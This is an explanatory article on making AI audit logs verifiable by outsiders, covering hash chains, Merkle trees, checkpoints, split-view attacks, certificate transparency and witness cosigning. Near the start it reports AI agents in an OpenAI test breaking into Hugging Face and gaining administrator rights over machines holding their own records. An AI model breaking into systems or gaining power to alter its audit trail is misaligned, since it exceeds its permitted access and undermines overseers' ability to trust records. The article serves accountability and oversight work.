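# Shared trust anchors and independent witnesses for AI audit records

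## Why one organisation's own log does not convince another

An AI audit record is a stored account of one event involving an AI system, such as an agent's call to an outside tool or a manager's approval of a new model version. The records, kept in order, make up a log. The log operator is the organisation that runs the log and signs its state, and it is usually the same organisation that built or used the AI system. This is a problem when an auditor, regulator, insurer, court or business partner has to rely on the records. Such an outsider, called a verifier, sees only what the operator hands over, and the operator may have a stake in what the records show. Shared trust anchors and independent witnesses give verifiers ways to check a log without just taking the operator's word.

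### Records from the party under investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, study how the agents had behaved, and METR published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI. They had no direct access to the relevant data on OpenAI's systems, so they requested datasets, and OpenAI supplied about 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agent runs. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed nothing to suggest otherwise.

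Nothing in the report suggests that OpenAI tampered with the records, and METR describes the company as very forthcoming. But METR often had little to check the records against except other material from OpenAI. The transcripts carried no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and tested its method on 20 exact times that OpenAI had looked up. To check how complete its collection was, METR drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message board activity. The test was sensible, but both the messages and the transcripts came from OpenAI.

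The agents themselves might also have altered the record. By OpenAI's own account, agents had gained administrator rights over the machines behind the message board by July 19, the day before OpenAI copied the board. METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the entries, but could not rule it out. If an outside party had held a short fingerprint of the board from July 13, the last day of the period METR was studying, METR could have tested whether the entries up to that day had changed since.

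### What an audit record contains

The fullest scheme for what to record comes from Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. They define an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events to the people who authorised them. "Tamper-evident" means that changes leave detectable traces; it does not mean that nobody can make them. The trail follows a language model through its whole life:

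| Stage | Technical events | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Data sources and licences, filtering, dataset versions, training configuration, evaluations | Approval to begin large-scale training, exceptions for particular data, release |
| Choice of base model | Model name and version, channel of supply, licence limits | Intended and excluded uses, responsible owner, authorisation to proceed |
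| Adaptation and evaluation | Further training runs, prompts, tool definitions, test results and their scope | Readiness for release, with any conditions or waivers |
| Deployment | Version in use, place and time, prompt policies, generation settings, safety filters | Go-live, rollout limits, authority to change or withdraw the system |
| Operation | Usage data, periodic checks, filter activity, incidents | Response to each incident, its evidence and its follow-up |

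Each event has the same core fields: an identifier, a time, the system, the actor, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, free-form details, two hashes and an optional signature. Records for agents can be much more detailed. The authorisation system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) adds a row for every authentication outcome and every decision on whether an agent may use a tool.

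In one of two cases invented by Ojewale and colleagues, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards a mortgage product that the underwriters later find unsuitable. The bank must establish which model version was live, with which prompts and settings, and who approved it. Its own risk team can probably work from an in-house log, since it can check the log by questioning the engineers and looking at backups. The customer's lawyer cannot check it that way, and a regulator may not want to.

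The other case involves two organisations from the start. A hospital group uses a vendor's assistant to draft visit notes, and its safety office finds that follow-up on abnormal test results has been late. The review needs both the vendor's training and evaluation records and the hospital's records of how doctors used the tool. Each organisation would presumably prefer the other to be at fault.

### Hashes, signatures and hash chains

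A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32-byte hashes. The same input always gives the same hash, even the smallest change to the input gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Someone who keeps only a document's hash can therefore check years later whether a copy of the document has changed.

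A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. The signer computes the signature with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that it belongs to exactly those bytes. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a draft internet standard, points out that a signed record proves that its issuer produced it, but not when it was created relative to neighbouring records or whether any records between them have been removed. An operator can therefore sign every record honestly and still show an auditor only some of them.

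The usual next step is a hash chain. Each record's hash covers the record's own content and the hash of the record before it:

hash of record *n* = SHA-256(content of record *n*, hash of record *n* − 1)

If somebody edits record 3 in a chain of five records, its stored hash no longer matches its content. Correcting that hash moves the mismatch to record 4, which still contains the old one, so the editor has to recompute the hashes of records 3, 4 and 5 to hide the edit. This hinders an intruder who can reach only one row of a database, and the chain also catches accidental damage. But the organisation that holds the whole log can easily recompute all three hashes and sign the result with its own key. Every link and signature is then valid, so only someone who kept the old hash of record 5 somewhere else could detect the edit.

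*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small Python library that chains together the steps behind an AI-assisted conclusion: the source documents, the passages a system retrieved, any data transformations, the model's output, the decision and a human's sign-off. Over 10,000 events, recording each event took 22.42 microseconds, about 93 times as long as adding it to a plain list (0.24 microseconds). The difference hardly matters in practice, since a single model call typically takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

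Nakrani then ran 2,000 tamper trials, 500 each for editing a field, swapping two events, deleting an event and inserting a forged one. Verification caught all 2,000. As Nakrani says, this follows from the construction, and the trials only confirm that the code works as designed. They did not test the case that matters most to an outsider, in which the forger makes a change and then rebuilds the rest of the chain. Nakrani concedes that an adversary who controls the storage could do this, and leaves the remedy, storing the latest hash externally, to future work. Recording took 38.90 microseconds per event in a trail of 100,000, so a forger could regenerate the entire trail in about four seconds.

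Cutting off the end of a chain is easier still. If the operator deletes the last ten records, the rest form a shorter chain with no broken link, because no remaining record refers to the deleted ones. An auditor who replays the chain can detect the cut only by already knowing from elsewhere how long the chain should be or what its last hash was. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, which claims too much about truncation when the auditor lacks that information.

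Other designers have reached the same conclusion. According to *aiAuthZ*, if a privileged user rewrites the whole table, the change can be detected only by comparing the table with an external copy of the latest hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues that an append-only log inside the operator's own domain may give evidence of tampering, but does not "remove the operator from the trust model".

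### Merkle trees

Hash chains also have a practical drawback. To check one record against the latest hash, a verifier needs at least every record from that one onward, and to check the whole log it needs all of them. At the speed Nakrani measured, replaying a billion events would take more than three hours, and the operator would object to handing over a billion confidential records. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach assume that the logger is untrusted and that auditors will challenge it. The logger must be able to prove that a given event is still in the log and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions. They proposed a tree of hashes for doing both efficiently, and most later systems use a close relative of it, the Merkle tree.

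A Merkle tree for eight records looks like this:

```
                 root
              /        \
            m            n
          /   \        /   \
         i     j      k     l
        / \   / \    / \   / \
       a   b c   d  e   f g   h
       1   2 3   4  5   6 7   8
```

The letters *a* to *h* stand for the hashes of records 1 to 8. Each letter above them is the hash of the two below it, so *i* is the hash of *a* and *b* together, and *m* is the hash of *i* and *j*. The hash at the top, called the root hash, depends on every record. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies that the computation puts one fixed byte in front of a record and a different one in front of a pair of hashes. Without these bytes, a cheat could present the pair *i* and *j* as a record, and its hash would be *m*, which is a genuine part of the tree.

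Suppose a verifier has record 4 and the root hash, and wants to know whether the record is in the log. Certificate Transparency's *How Log Proofs Work* uses an example with the same lettering. The operator sends three hashes, *c*, *i* and *n*. The verifier then

- hashes record 4 to get *d*;
- hashes *c* with *d* to get *j*;
- hashes *i* with *j* to get *m*;
- hashes *m* with *n* and compares the result with the root hash.

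If the two roots match, record 4 is in the log unaltered, because finding three other hashes that lead from a different record to the same root would mean breaking the hash function. The three hashes are called an inclusion proof. The verifier learns only a few hashes about the other seven records, which is useful when those records contain medical notes or a bank's customer data.

A consistency proof, by contrast, lets a verifier check that a later state of the log only adds to an earlier one. Suppose the verifier saved the root hash when the log held six records. That root was the hash of *m* and *k*, since records 1 to 4 sit under *m* and records 5 and 6 under *k*. The log now holds eight records, and the operator sends *k*, *l* and *m*. The verifier hashes *m* with *k* and compares the result with the saved root. Then it hashes *k* with *l* to get *n*, and *m* with *n* to get the new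 root. If both roots match, the first six records are unchanged and in the same order. If the operator had altered record 2 in the meantime, *m* would have changed, and no single value of *m* would produce both roots.

These proofs stay small because doubling the log adds only one level to the tree. Thirty levels can hold a little over a billion (2³⁰) records, so an inclusion proof in a log that size needs about 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 960 bytes. *Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries* uses the same figure in an estimate for a messaging service with a billion users. Consistency proofs grow just as slowly. Certificate Transparency gives 24 hashes for a log of 10 million entries and 25 for one of 20 million.

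The consistency proof worked only because the verifier had kept the older root. *Verifiable data structures*, from transparency.dev, explains that an auditor without a historical record of root hashes cannot detect an operator who changes a record and recalculates the entire tree. The tree therefore has the same weakness as the chain, but outsiders need to keep only one hash instead of the whole log.

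### Checkpoints and split views

In practice, outsiders keep a checkpoint, which is the log operator's signed statement of the log's size and root hash at one moment. Older texts, including one by Laurie and colleagues, call it a "signed tree head". A text format described on pkg.go.dev, a documentation site for the Go programming language, fits the number of records, the root hash, optional extra data and the signatures into a few lines. A checkpoint is more useful than a bare root hash because the operator cannot easily deny having signed it.

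An organisation can sign two different versions of its own log. The bank with the mortgage chatbot, for example, could keep one version in which record 4 shows that a manager waived a safety test, and another in which record 4 shows that the test took place. It could then give an internal investigator checkpoints and proofs from the first version, and give its insurer those from the second. Both versions hold eight records, and both sets of inclusion proofs are valid. If the bank adds each new record to both versions, the consistency proofs for each are valid too. Presenting different histories of a log to different parties is called a split view, or equivocation.

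Laurie and colleagues accept that a forked log can evade the auditing methods in their standard, and conclude that verifiers must treat each log as a trusted third party unless other mechanisms deal with the problem. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), which concerns hardware benchmarks, notes that a Merkle root alone does not prevent forking. Mih explains that a lone verifier cannot detect a fork because the operator can satisfy the consistency check on each branch separately. Noticing the fork takes someone who remembers what the operator signed before.

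If the insurer and the investigator compare checkpoints and find two with the same log size but different root hashes, both validly signed by the bank, they have proof of the bank's misconduct. But they may not know of each other, and the bank may control the channel between them. *Fortress* (2026) describes the second problem for users of a messaging server who want to audit that same server. The server shows one version to Alice and another to Bob, and intercepts any message that might reveal the difference. The main answer to both problems is independent witnesses, who sign a checkpoint only after checking that it extends the last one they signed for that log.

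### Two meanings of "trust anchor"

Comparing checkpoints doesn't help a verifier that cannot tell who signed them. A trust anchor, in the strict sense, is a public key, tied to a named holder, that a verifier accepts without further proof. Every system of signatures needs at least one, because each key's holder can vouch for another key, but the verifier has to start with a key that it simply accepts. Laurie and colleagues use the term this way. Their logs record the certificates that identify websites, and a log accepts a certificate only if its chain of signatures leads back to a certificate authority that the log already accepts.

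Work on AI audit logs often uses "anchor" more loosely, for an outside place that holds a hash of the log. In *aiAuthZ*, the "external anchor" may be a storage bucket locked against changes, or a public log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* uses a blockchain and mentions timestamping services as an alternative. Separate terms for these are clearer. Anchoring is depositing a record or a checkpoint with an outside service so that later changes become detectable. An anchor service accepts the deposit and returns signed proof of receipt.

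The loose sense depends on the strict one. An outside deposit fixes what the log looked like at a certain time. To check the signed proof of that deposit, the verifier needs the anchor service's public key and a reason to believe the key belongs to that service. A regulator that does not accept the key cannot rely on a bank's deposits, even if the bank anchors its log every hour.

### What a distrustful verifier wants to know

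"Verifying a log" can mean several different checks, and transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* cautions that it is easy to do only some of them and think the log is fully verified. A verifier with no reason to trust the operator wants to know that the record is unaltered, that everyone sees the same log, and that nothing is missing.

Inclusion and consistency proofs can show whether the record is unaltered, provided that the operator gave the checkpoint behind them to someone else before it had a motive to change anything. A checkpoint first produced during a lawsuit proves only that the log has not changed since then. The operator cannot prove alone that everyone sees the same log. That requires at least one other party that keeps its own record of what it has seen, and a way to reach that party that the operator does not control.

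Checking whether anything is missing is harder, because a record may have been removed from the log or may never have entered it. Removing a record after an outsider has received a checkpoint that covers it breaks the next consistency proof, so the removal is detectable. A record that never entered the log leaves no such trace. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its design goals. The recorder protects the events that reach it but does not guarantee that all of them do. Mih adds that a log, even with witnesses, cannot prove that the producer has no other log. METR encountered incomplete records at OpenAI, where most of its transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the computing environments had reset during the runs. No hash of the stored transcripts could have revealed what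 was in the lost parts.

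## Certificate transparency, the main precedent

For more than a decade, web browsers have used public Merkle-tree logs to check certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. This scheme, called certificate transparency, has been tested by fraud, carelessness and broken hardware, as most designs for AI audit records have not yet been.

When a customer opens a bank's website, the site sends the browser a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular domain name. Browsers accept certificates from hundreds of authorities, and normally any of them can issue one for any domain. In 2011 attackers broke into one authority, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and issued hundreds of fraudulent certificates, including one that worked for Google's subdomains. Anyone able to intercept a user's traffic could use that certificate to pose as Google.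 As the security firm Encryption Consulting points out, no public record of issued certificates existed at the time, so Google could not look up who had issued certificates in its name.

Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper began work on a remedy the same year, and the Internet Engineering Task Force published it in June 2013 as a standard called RFC 6962. Browsers still follow that version. *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (Ayer, 2025) describes the 2021 revision by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling as dead on arrival, partly because it was incompatible with everything already running.

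### From the authority to the monitor

Suppose the bank wants a certificate for its website. It applies to an authority, which checks that the bank controls the domain. The authority then draws up a precertificate, which contains the details that will go into the final certificate but is not accepted by browsers, and sends it to several logs.

Each log checks that the precertificate comes from an authority on its list, and returns a "signed certificate timestamp". In it, the log operator states when it received the precertificate and promises to add it to the Merkle tree within a set period, usually 24 hours on older logs. The delay was a concession to the authorities, who could then issue certificates without waiting for the log to update the tree. The authority copies the timestamps into the final certificate and gives it to the bank.

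When a customer's browser opens the site, it checks the signatures on the promises against a list of log operators' public keys that the browser maker supplies. It does not check whether the certificate was actually added to the logs. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026) examined the major browsers and found none that requests inclusion proofs itself, for reasons of efficiency and privacy. Each request would reveal to a log operator which site the user was visiting.

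Monitors download every new entry in the log and use consistency proofs to confirm that no earlier entry has been changed or removed. A commercial monitor searches the entries for its customers' domain names and alerts them to each new certificate. The monitor cannot tell on its own whether a certificate is fraudulent, so the customer checks it against the certificates it applied for.

If a fraudster gets an authority to issue a certificate for the bank's domain, browsers should reject it unless it is in the logs, where the bank can find it. This doesn't stop an authority from issuing the certificate, and the fraud can continue until the bank reads the alert, complains and has the certificate cancelled.

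### Chrome's acceptance rule

The pressure on authorities comes from browsers that refuse certificates without enough promises. Google's Chrome began requiring them in 2015 for certificates with extra identity checks, and in April 2018 for all new certificates. Firefox followed on desktop computers in February 2025. Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* sets these conditions for promises embedded in a certificate, which is how most sites deliver them:

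| Certificate valid for | Promises from different logs | Different log operators |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 180 days | At least 2 | At least 2 |
| More than 180 days | At least 3 | At least 2 |

At least one promise must come from a log that is still in good standing when the browser checks. The others may come from logs that Chrome has since retired, provided the promises predate the retirement. A website can also send promises separately while setting up the connection. Chrome then requires two promises from logs that are run by different operators and are still in good standing. If a copy of Chrome has gone 70 days without a fresh list of logs, it stops enforcing the rule, since an old list might cause it to reject good certificates.

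Small mistakes by an authority can lead browsers to reject its certificates. In December 2025 Ayer, whose company runs a monitoring service, reported that in one week 16 authorities had issued certificates that some or all mainstream browsers rejected. Most had relied on logs that Chrome or Apple did not yet list as ready for use. One of them, Cybertrust Japan, also left a field empty when it copied promises from a newer kind of log, which invalidated the log operators' signatures. Visitors to the affected sites saw a full-page warning. Cybertrust Japan could have caught the signature error by checking each promise before using it, and Ayer notes that earlier incidents had already shown the need for this check.

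Until this year, an authority could also deliberately leave a certificate out of the logs, though browsers would then reject it. Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) no longer allows this for the authorities Chrome trusts. Since 15 June 2026, they must enter every precertificate for a website in at least one recognised log before issuing the certificate.

### The move to tiled logs

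Running a log turned out to be expensive. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, was paying nearly seven figures a year to keep its logs in the cloud. Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013. Each six-month portion of its log filled a database of 7 to 10 terabytes, and one test log failed when it hit the database software's limit of 16 tebibytes. Monitors that tried to read a whole log could overload it. When operators limited the rate of requests in response, monitors took longer to find bad certificates.

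Older logs look up or compute an answer to each request, while a tiled log, following a design that Filippo Valsorda proposed in 2023, publishes the tree as plain files. Each file, or tile, holds 256 certificates or 256 hashes from one level of the tree. Because 256 is 2⁸, a reader can compute the eight levels above a tile of hashes from that tile alone. Four tiles are therefore enough for an inclusion proof in a log of a billion entries. Full tiles never change, so ordinary web caches can serve them to any number of readers.

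Tiled logs also shorten the delay between promising to add a certificate and adding it. Important older logs had missed their 24-hour deadline several times, and browsers can stop trusting a log for this. A tiled log normally adds the certificate to the tree first, then returns a promise that includes the certificate's position. In DeBlasio (2025), *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, the Chrome team set a maximum delay of one minute. It allowed some delay because an operator could assign a certificate's position slightly before publishing the tile. A promise from a tiled log is therefore close to a proof of inclusion, but a dishonest operator could still break it.

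From version 134, in March 2025, Chrome accepted tiled logs, but only if a certificate also carried at least one promise from an older-style log. DeBlasio explained this condition in *Discussion* (2025) that November. The new software might have failed in several logs at once, monitors that could not yet read tiles would have missed certificates, and Chrome wanted operators to keep the older logs running in the meantime. By then Chrome recognised tiled logs from three operators, and DeBlasio proposed dropping the condition and letting certificate authorities rely on the change from mid-March 2026 at the earliest.

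Chrome has since dropped it and now counts promises from both kinds of log equally. In an April 2026 discussion of Valsorda's *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (2026), Rob Stradling of the authority Sectigo said that Apple still required one older-style promise, so a certificate meant to work in every browser needed one. Let's Encrypt had shut down its older logs in February and begun to prefer tiled logs on 27 March. The other large authorities still mostly used logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo, and Google's own authority expected to start submitting to tiled logs in the second half of 2026.

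### What the logs caught and what nobody read

The best-known success came in September 2015, when Google found a precertificate for google.com in the logs that it had never requested. Thawte, an authority owned by Symantec, had issued it. Symantec described it as a test and at first reported 23 such certificates. Google then found more by searching the logs, and the count of certificates issued without the domain owners' knowledge rose to 187. Google required Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016, and in 2017 it announced that Chrome would stop trusting Symantec's existing certificates. The logs helped because Google could check Symantec's account against records that Symantec did not control. METR had no such independent records when it studied the transcripts from OpenAI.

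The certificates for 1.1.1.1 are a less encouraging case. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a public service at that address for looking up domain names. In September 2025 it emerged that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued certificates for the address without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare counted 12, dating from February 2024 to August 2025. They had been in public logs, in some cases for a year and a half. Cloudflare sells its own monitoring service, but the alerts had not worked properly for certificates that name a numerical address. Fina said it had issued the certificates in internal tests, and Cloudflare found no sign of misuse. Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not trust Fina, but Microsoft did.

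The Merkle proofs for those certificates could all have been valid, and an independent witness would not have flagged them because it does not read the entries. Detecting them required someone who knew what a legitimate certificate for 1.1.1.1 looked like to read the log, and nobody with that knowledge did so for 18 months.

### Logs that fail by accident

In June 2021, DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log signed a checkpoint whose root hash did not match the log's entries. A single bit had flipped in the stored hash of one certificate, probably because of a hardware fault, and the error carried up to the root. DigiCert could not repair the log, because a correct tree would have had a different root and failed the consistency check against the signed checkpoint. The log had to stop taking new certificates.

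An outsider could not have told this accident from tampering by the mismatch alone, because both leave a signed root that does not fit the data. An innocent explanation was credible because the two hashes differed by exactly one bit, whereas an edited certificate would have produced a completely different hash. An AI company that anchors its logs should expect similar faults over the years, and it needs a way to explain them to people who have reason to suspect tampering.

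Websites kept working after the loss because their certificates also carried promises from other logs. The same arrangement protects against stolen keys. Apple retired another DigiCert log, effective 4 May 2020, because its signing key may have been compromised. Apple still accepted earlier promises from that log if the certificate also had one from a log that Apple currently approved. The second promise matters because a thief with the key can backdate a promise to before the theft.

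### Attacks by a dishonest log

Certificate transparency moves trust from hundreds of certificate authorities to a few log operators, some of which are authorities themselves. Treitz and Künnemann examined what happens if the operators are dishonest too. Assuming that nobody can break the underlying cryptography, they modelled the system in Tamarin, a program that either finds an attack on a protocol or proves that none exists. They tested for a property they call accountable authenticity, which means that after a browser has accepted a false certificate, the evidence identifies everyone who caused this and no one who is innocent.

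In an *omission attack*, a log operator signs a promise to add a certificate to the tree but never does. Suppose an authority issues a false certificate for the bank's domain and two log operators collude with it. The browser accepts the certificate because it carries valid promises from both operators. The bank's monitor reads both logs in full and doesn't find the certificate. The only evidence is the certificate and its broken promises, which are on the victim's computer.

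In a *partition attack*, or split view, the operator keeps one tree that includes the false certificate and another that omits it, and shows the monitor the second. The attack would work even against a browser that asked for an inclusion proof, because the operator could answer the browser from the first tree. The operator can usually tell a monitor from a browser, since a monitor downloads every entry and a browser would ask about only one.

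Because of these attacks, plain certificate transparency provides accountable authenticity only if the logs are honest. If the monitor is honest but a log is not, Tamarin finds an attack in which nobody gets the blame. Treitz and Künnemann then tested two additions to the system:

| System | Who must be honest for a dishonest authority to be identified | Can a dishonest log be identified? |
|---|---|---|
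| Plain certificate transparency | The monitor and the logs | No |
| With auditing of promises | The monitor | Yes |
| With gossip about checkpoints | The monitor and the logs | Yes |

#### Auditing promises

Some Chrome users let the browser send Google a random sample of the certificates it encounters, along with the logs' signed promises to include them by a deadline. Google's monitor then checks whether the logs contain those certificates. If one is missing after the deadline, the signed promise is proof that the log operator failed to include it, so the system no longer depends on the logs being honest. The certificate also carries the issuing authority's signature, so if the domain owner confirms that the certificate is false, the signature identifies the authority responsible.

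The guarantee applies only to certificates that someone actually audits. If each use of a false certificate has a probability *p* of being audited, the chance of catching an attack on *n* users is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in a thousand, an attack on 5,000 participating users would have a 99% chance of being detected, and an attack on ten would have about a 1% chance. This kind of auditing is therefore much better at catching mass surveillance than at catching an attack on one dissident.

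The auditing also reduces privacy somewhat, because the samples reveal which websites people visit. Hardenize, a security company, reported that Google at first limited auditing to users who were already sharing information with it. Google runs the only monitor that receives the samples, so the system now relies on trust in Google instead of trust in the logs. Treitz and Künnemann point out that Google could receive a false certificate and ignore it, and nobody could prove that it had. They suggest that the monitor send the browser a signed receipt. In their model, these receipts allow dishonest authorities, logs and monitors to be identified, but no one has worked out the idea in practice.

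Auditing also changed Chrome's acceptance rule. In the early years, Chrome required every certificate to carry a promise from one of Google's own logs, so that Google could always trust at least one log behind it. *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) dates the first auditing to March 2021 and the end of the requirement to April 2022.

Certificates that nobody audits still depend on the older assumption, which is demanding. Treitz and Künnemann count seven log operators that Chrome trusts. An attacker needs promises from only two of them and can choose which two, so at least six of the seven must be unwilling to collude. Adding more operators gives the attacker more pairs to choose from. Requiring promises from more operators makes the attack harder, but it also causes more certificates to fail when logs break down.

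#### Gossip

In gossip, browsers share only the checkpoints they have received from logs, instead of sending certificates to a central monitor. Others compare these checkpoints with their own to expose split views. This looks more private because a checkpoint contains no information about which site a user visited. Treitz and Künnemann modelled a version in which browsers send their checkpoints to a monitor.

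Gossip exposes a partition attack. The monitor asks the log operator for a consistency proof between the browser's checkpoint and the log's current one, the operator cannot supply it, and the monitor correctly blames the operator. But the monitor still does not have the hidden certificate. It cannot tell whether the certificate was false, since the operator might have hidden a legitimate one. It also cannot tell whether an authority took part, because the authority's signature is on the certificate and not on the checkpoint. Even with gossip, holding authorities accountable therefore still depends on the assumption that logs are honest.

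The privacy advantage is also smaller than it first appears, because the browser in this model must first request an inclusion proof from the log. Browser makers never adopted the idea, and browsers have no ordinary way to exchange data with one another.

### What carries over to AI records

The result about gossip applies to AI audit logs. If a bank deposits only checkpoints with an outside service and later rewrites its log, the mismatch proves that the bank changed something, but it does not show what the original record contained or which manager had signed it. To establish that, somebody outside the bank must hold the record itself, as a browser holds a certificate. Sometimes a customer does. A customer who kept the transcript of a mortgage chat, along with the bank's signed promise to log it, could ask an auditor to look for the transcript in the log, much as Google's monitor does with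 certificates.

On the other hand, certificate transparency relies on a separation of roles that AI records lack. A certificate authority that wants to hide a certificate from monitors needs help from at least two log operators, while an AI company that keeps its own log can hide a record by itself.

Certificates are also public by nature. Some website owners objected to logging because it revealed domain names they wanted to keep private, and DigiCert used to leave their certificates out on request. It announced that it would log all new public certificates from June 2026 and told those customers to use private certificates instead. A hospital cannot solve the problem that way, because its records of an AI assistant's work contain patients' notes and still need to be checkable. If outsiders cannot read the entries, no independent monitor can check them as Google checked Symantec's certificates.

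Certificates are practical to read at scale because they all follow the same format and name their domains in a known place. Ayer's company keeps the contents of every certificate log in one 51-terabyte database, and could search it for the faulty certificates of December 2025. Records of AI agents, by contrast, range from a tool call to a waiver of a safety test, and each organisation writes them differently. A domain owner can also recognise a false certificate at a glance, while someone reading that a manager approved a model at 3 p.m. usually cannot tell whether that is true.

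Certificates are also short-lived. At the end of 2025, a new certificate could be valid for at most 398 days, so an operator could limit a log to certificates that expired in the same six months and shut it down after the last one expired. But an audit record may become important only when a lawsuit starts years later, so whoever holds the proofs has to keep them, and the means of checking them, for much longer than any certificate log needs to last.

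The hardest part of certificate transparency to reproduce for AI audit records is the browser's power to reject a certificate. A rejected certificate is useless to the website that bought it, which is why the errors in December 2025 came to light within days. An AI agent's payment goes through whether or not anyone logs it, and a badly copied signature in its record might go unnoticed until a court asks for the evidence. Where the agent needs another organisation's cooperation, that organisation could make a check similar to the browser's. A payment company, for example, could decline any request from the agent that lacks a valid receipt from a log the company accepts. When an AI system works entirely inside one organisation, no outside party can refuse, so the pressure to log would have to come from a contract, an insurer or the law.

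## How independent witnesses stop a log from showing two histories

In certificate transparency, most checks on a log happen after a browser has already accepted the certificate, whereas a witness checks the log beforehand. A witness's signature on a checkpoint is called a cosignature, and a verifier that relies on witnesses refuses any checkpoint with too few cosignatures.

### The case for checking first

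Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) worried about stolen keys as much as about dishonest operators in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*. Certificate authorities, timestamping services and software publishers sign statements that other people's computers accept automatically. A thief who has one of their signing keys can therefore sign a false statement and show it to a single victim without the key's owner finding out.

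Checking afterwards gives that victim only limited protection. If the browser consults a log only after the page has loaded, the attacker has time to install malware that disables the check. An attacker who controls the victim's internet connection can also block access to every honest log. If the victim never uses another connection, the fraud may never be detected.

Syta and colleagues proposed that the authority first send each statement to a group of witnesses and attach their cosignatures to it. The victim's computer already has the witnesses' public keys, so it can check the cosignatures without contacting anyone. To fool a computer that requires ten cosignatures without showing the false statement to an honest witness, an attacker needs the authority's key and the keys of ten witnesses. An attacker with fewer witness keys has to ask at least one honest witness to sign. That witness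 may well do so, because it often can't tell a false certificate from a genuine one, but it will then have seen the statement.

CoSi, a system built by Syta and colleagues, avoids the delay of collecting thousands of signatures one at a time by arranging the witnesses in a tree. Each witness combines the signatures from the witnesses below it with its own. The result is a single signature of about 100 bytes, however many witnesses took part, with a note of any that were missing. The largest test had 33,825 simulated witnesses on 32 physical machines, with an artificial delay of 200 milliseconds for each round trip between two witnesses. With 8,192 witnesses, a round of signing took slightly over two seconds on average and always less than three. Larger groups took longer, partly because each machine was running hundreds of witnesses. Collecting separate signatures was faster for small groups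 but became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses.

Syta and colleagues also added CoSi to Google's certificate log software, which took 315 lines of changes and less than a week of one person's work. Browsers would have gained little from it at the time, because they checked the logs' promises to include certificates and ignored the checkpoints that carried the cosignatures.

Today's witness networks are small enough to use separate signatures. A delay of a second or two would not be an obstacle for an AI company that wants its log cosigned every few minutes.

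### What a witness checks

Most current witnesses follow a protocol from C2SP, a project that publishes open specifications for cryptographic software. According to *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a witness has a list of log operators' public keys and needs to keep only the latest checkpoint it has verified for each log.

Suppose the bank's log held six records when the witness last signed, and now holds eight.

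1. The bank sends the old size (six), a consistency proof and its signed checkpoint for eight records.
2. The witness checks that it knows this log and that the bank's signature is valid.
3. The witness checks that six is the size of the last checkpoint it signed for this log. If it isn't, the witness rejects the request and replies with the size it has on file.
4. The witness checks the consistency proof against the root hash in its own storage.
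5. The witness saves the new checkpoint.
6. The witness returns a cosignature with the current time.

For the eight-record tree described earlier, the proof consists of the three hashes *k*, *l* and *m*. The protocol allows at most 63 hashes, or about two kilobytes, however large the log is. The request contains no records, so a hospital can have its log cosigned without showing the witness any patient's notes. The same witness can serve logs of certificates, software and AI records because it does not need to interpret the records. It also cannot check whether they are true, so it will cosign a log full of false records.

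Suppose the bank has a second version of the log, in which record 4 shows a safety test that never took place. It sends the witness the checkpoint for this version, which also has eight records. The sizes match but the root hashes differ, so the witness rejects it. If the bank adds a ninth record to the second version and tries again, it needs a consistency proof from the first version's root hash, and no such proof exists. The attempt is also risky for the bank, because each request carries its signature and the protocol lets the witness keep a rejected request as possible evidence of misconduct.

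A witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare against when it first receives one from a log. The bank gives the old size as zero and sends no proof, and the witness accepts the checkpoint as it stands. If the bank rewrote its log the day before it enrolled the witness, the cosignature covers the rewritten version.

### Old checkpoints and lost memory

A log operator can deceive a monitor without creating a second history, by showing it an old checkpoint. Sigsum (2021), a project that runs transparency logs for signed checksums, described the attack in its design notes. For example, witnesses might sign seven checkpoints in order, *a* to *g*, and the operator might slip a malicious record into the log just before *g*. A verifier accepts the record because its inclusion proof leads to a properly cosigned checkpoint. The operator tells the monitor that *c* is still the latest, so the monitor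 never sees the record, or sees it much later. Nobody can prove afterwards that the operator or a witness broke a rule, because every checkpoint belongs to the same history and every witness signed honestly.

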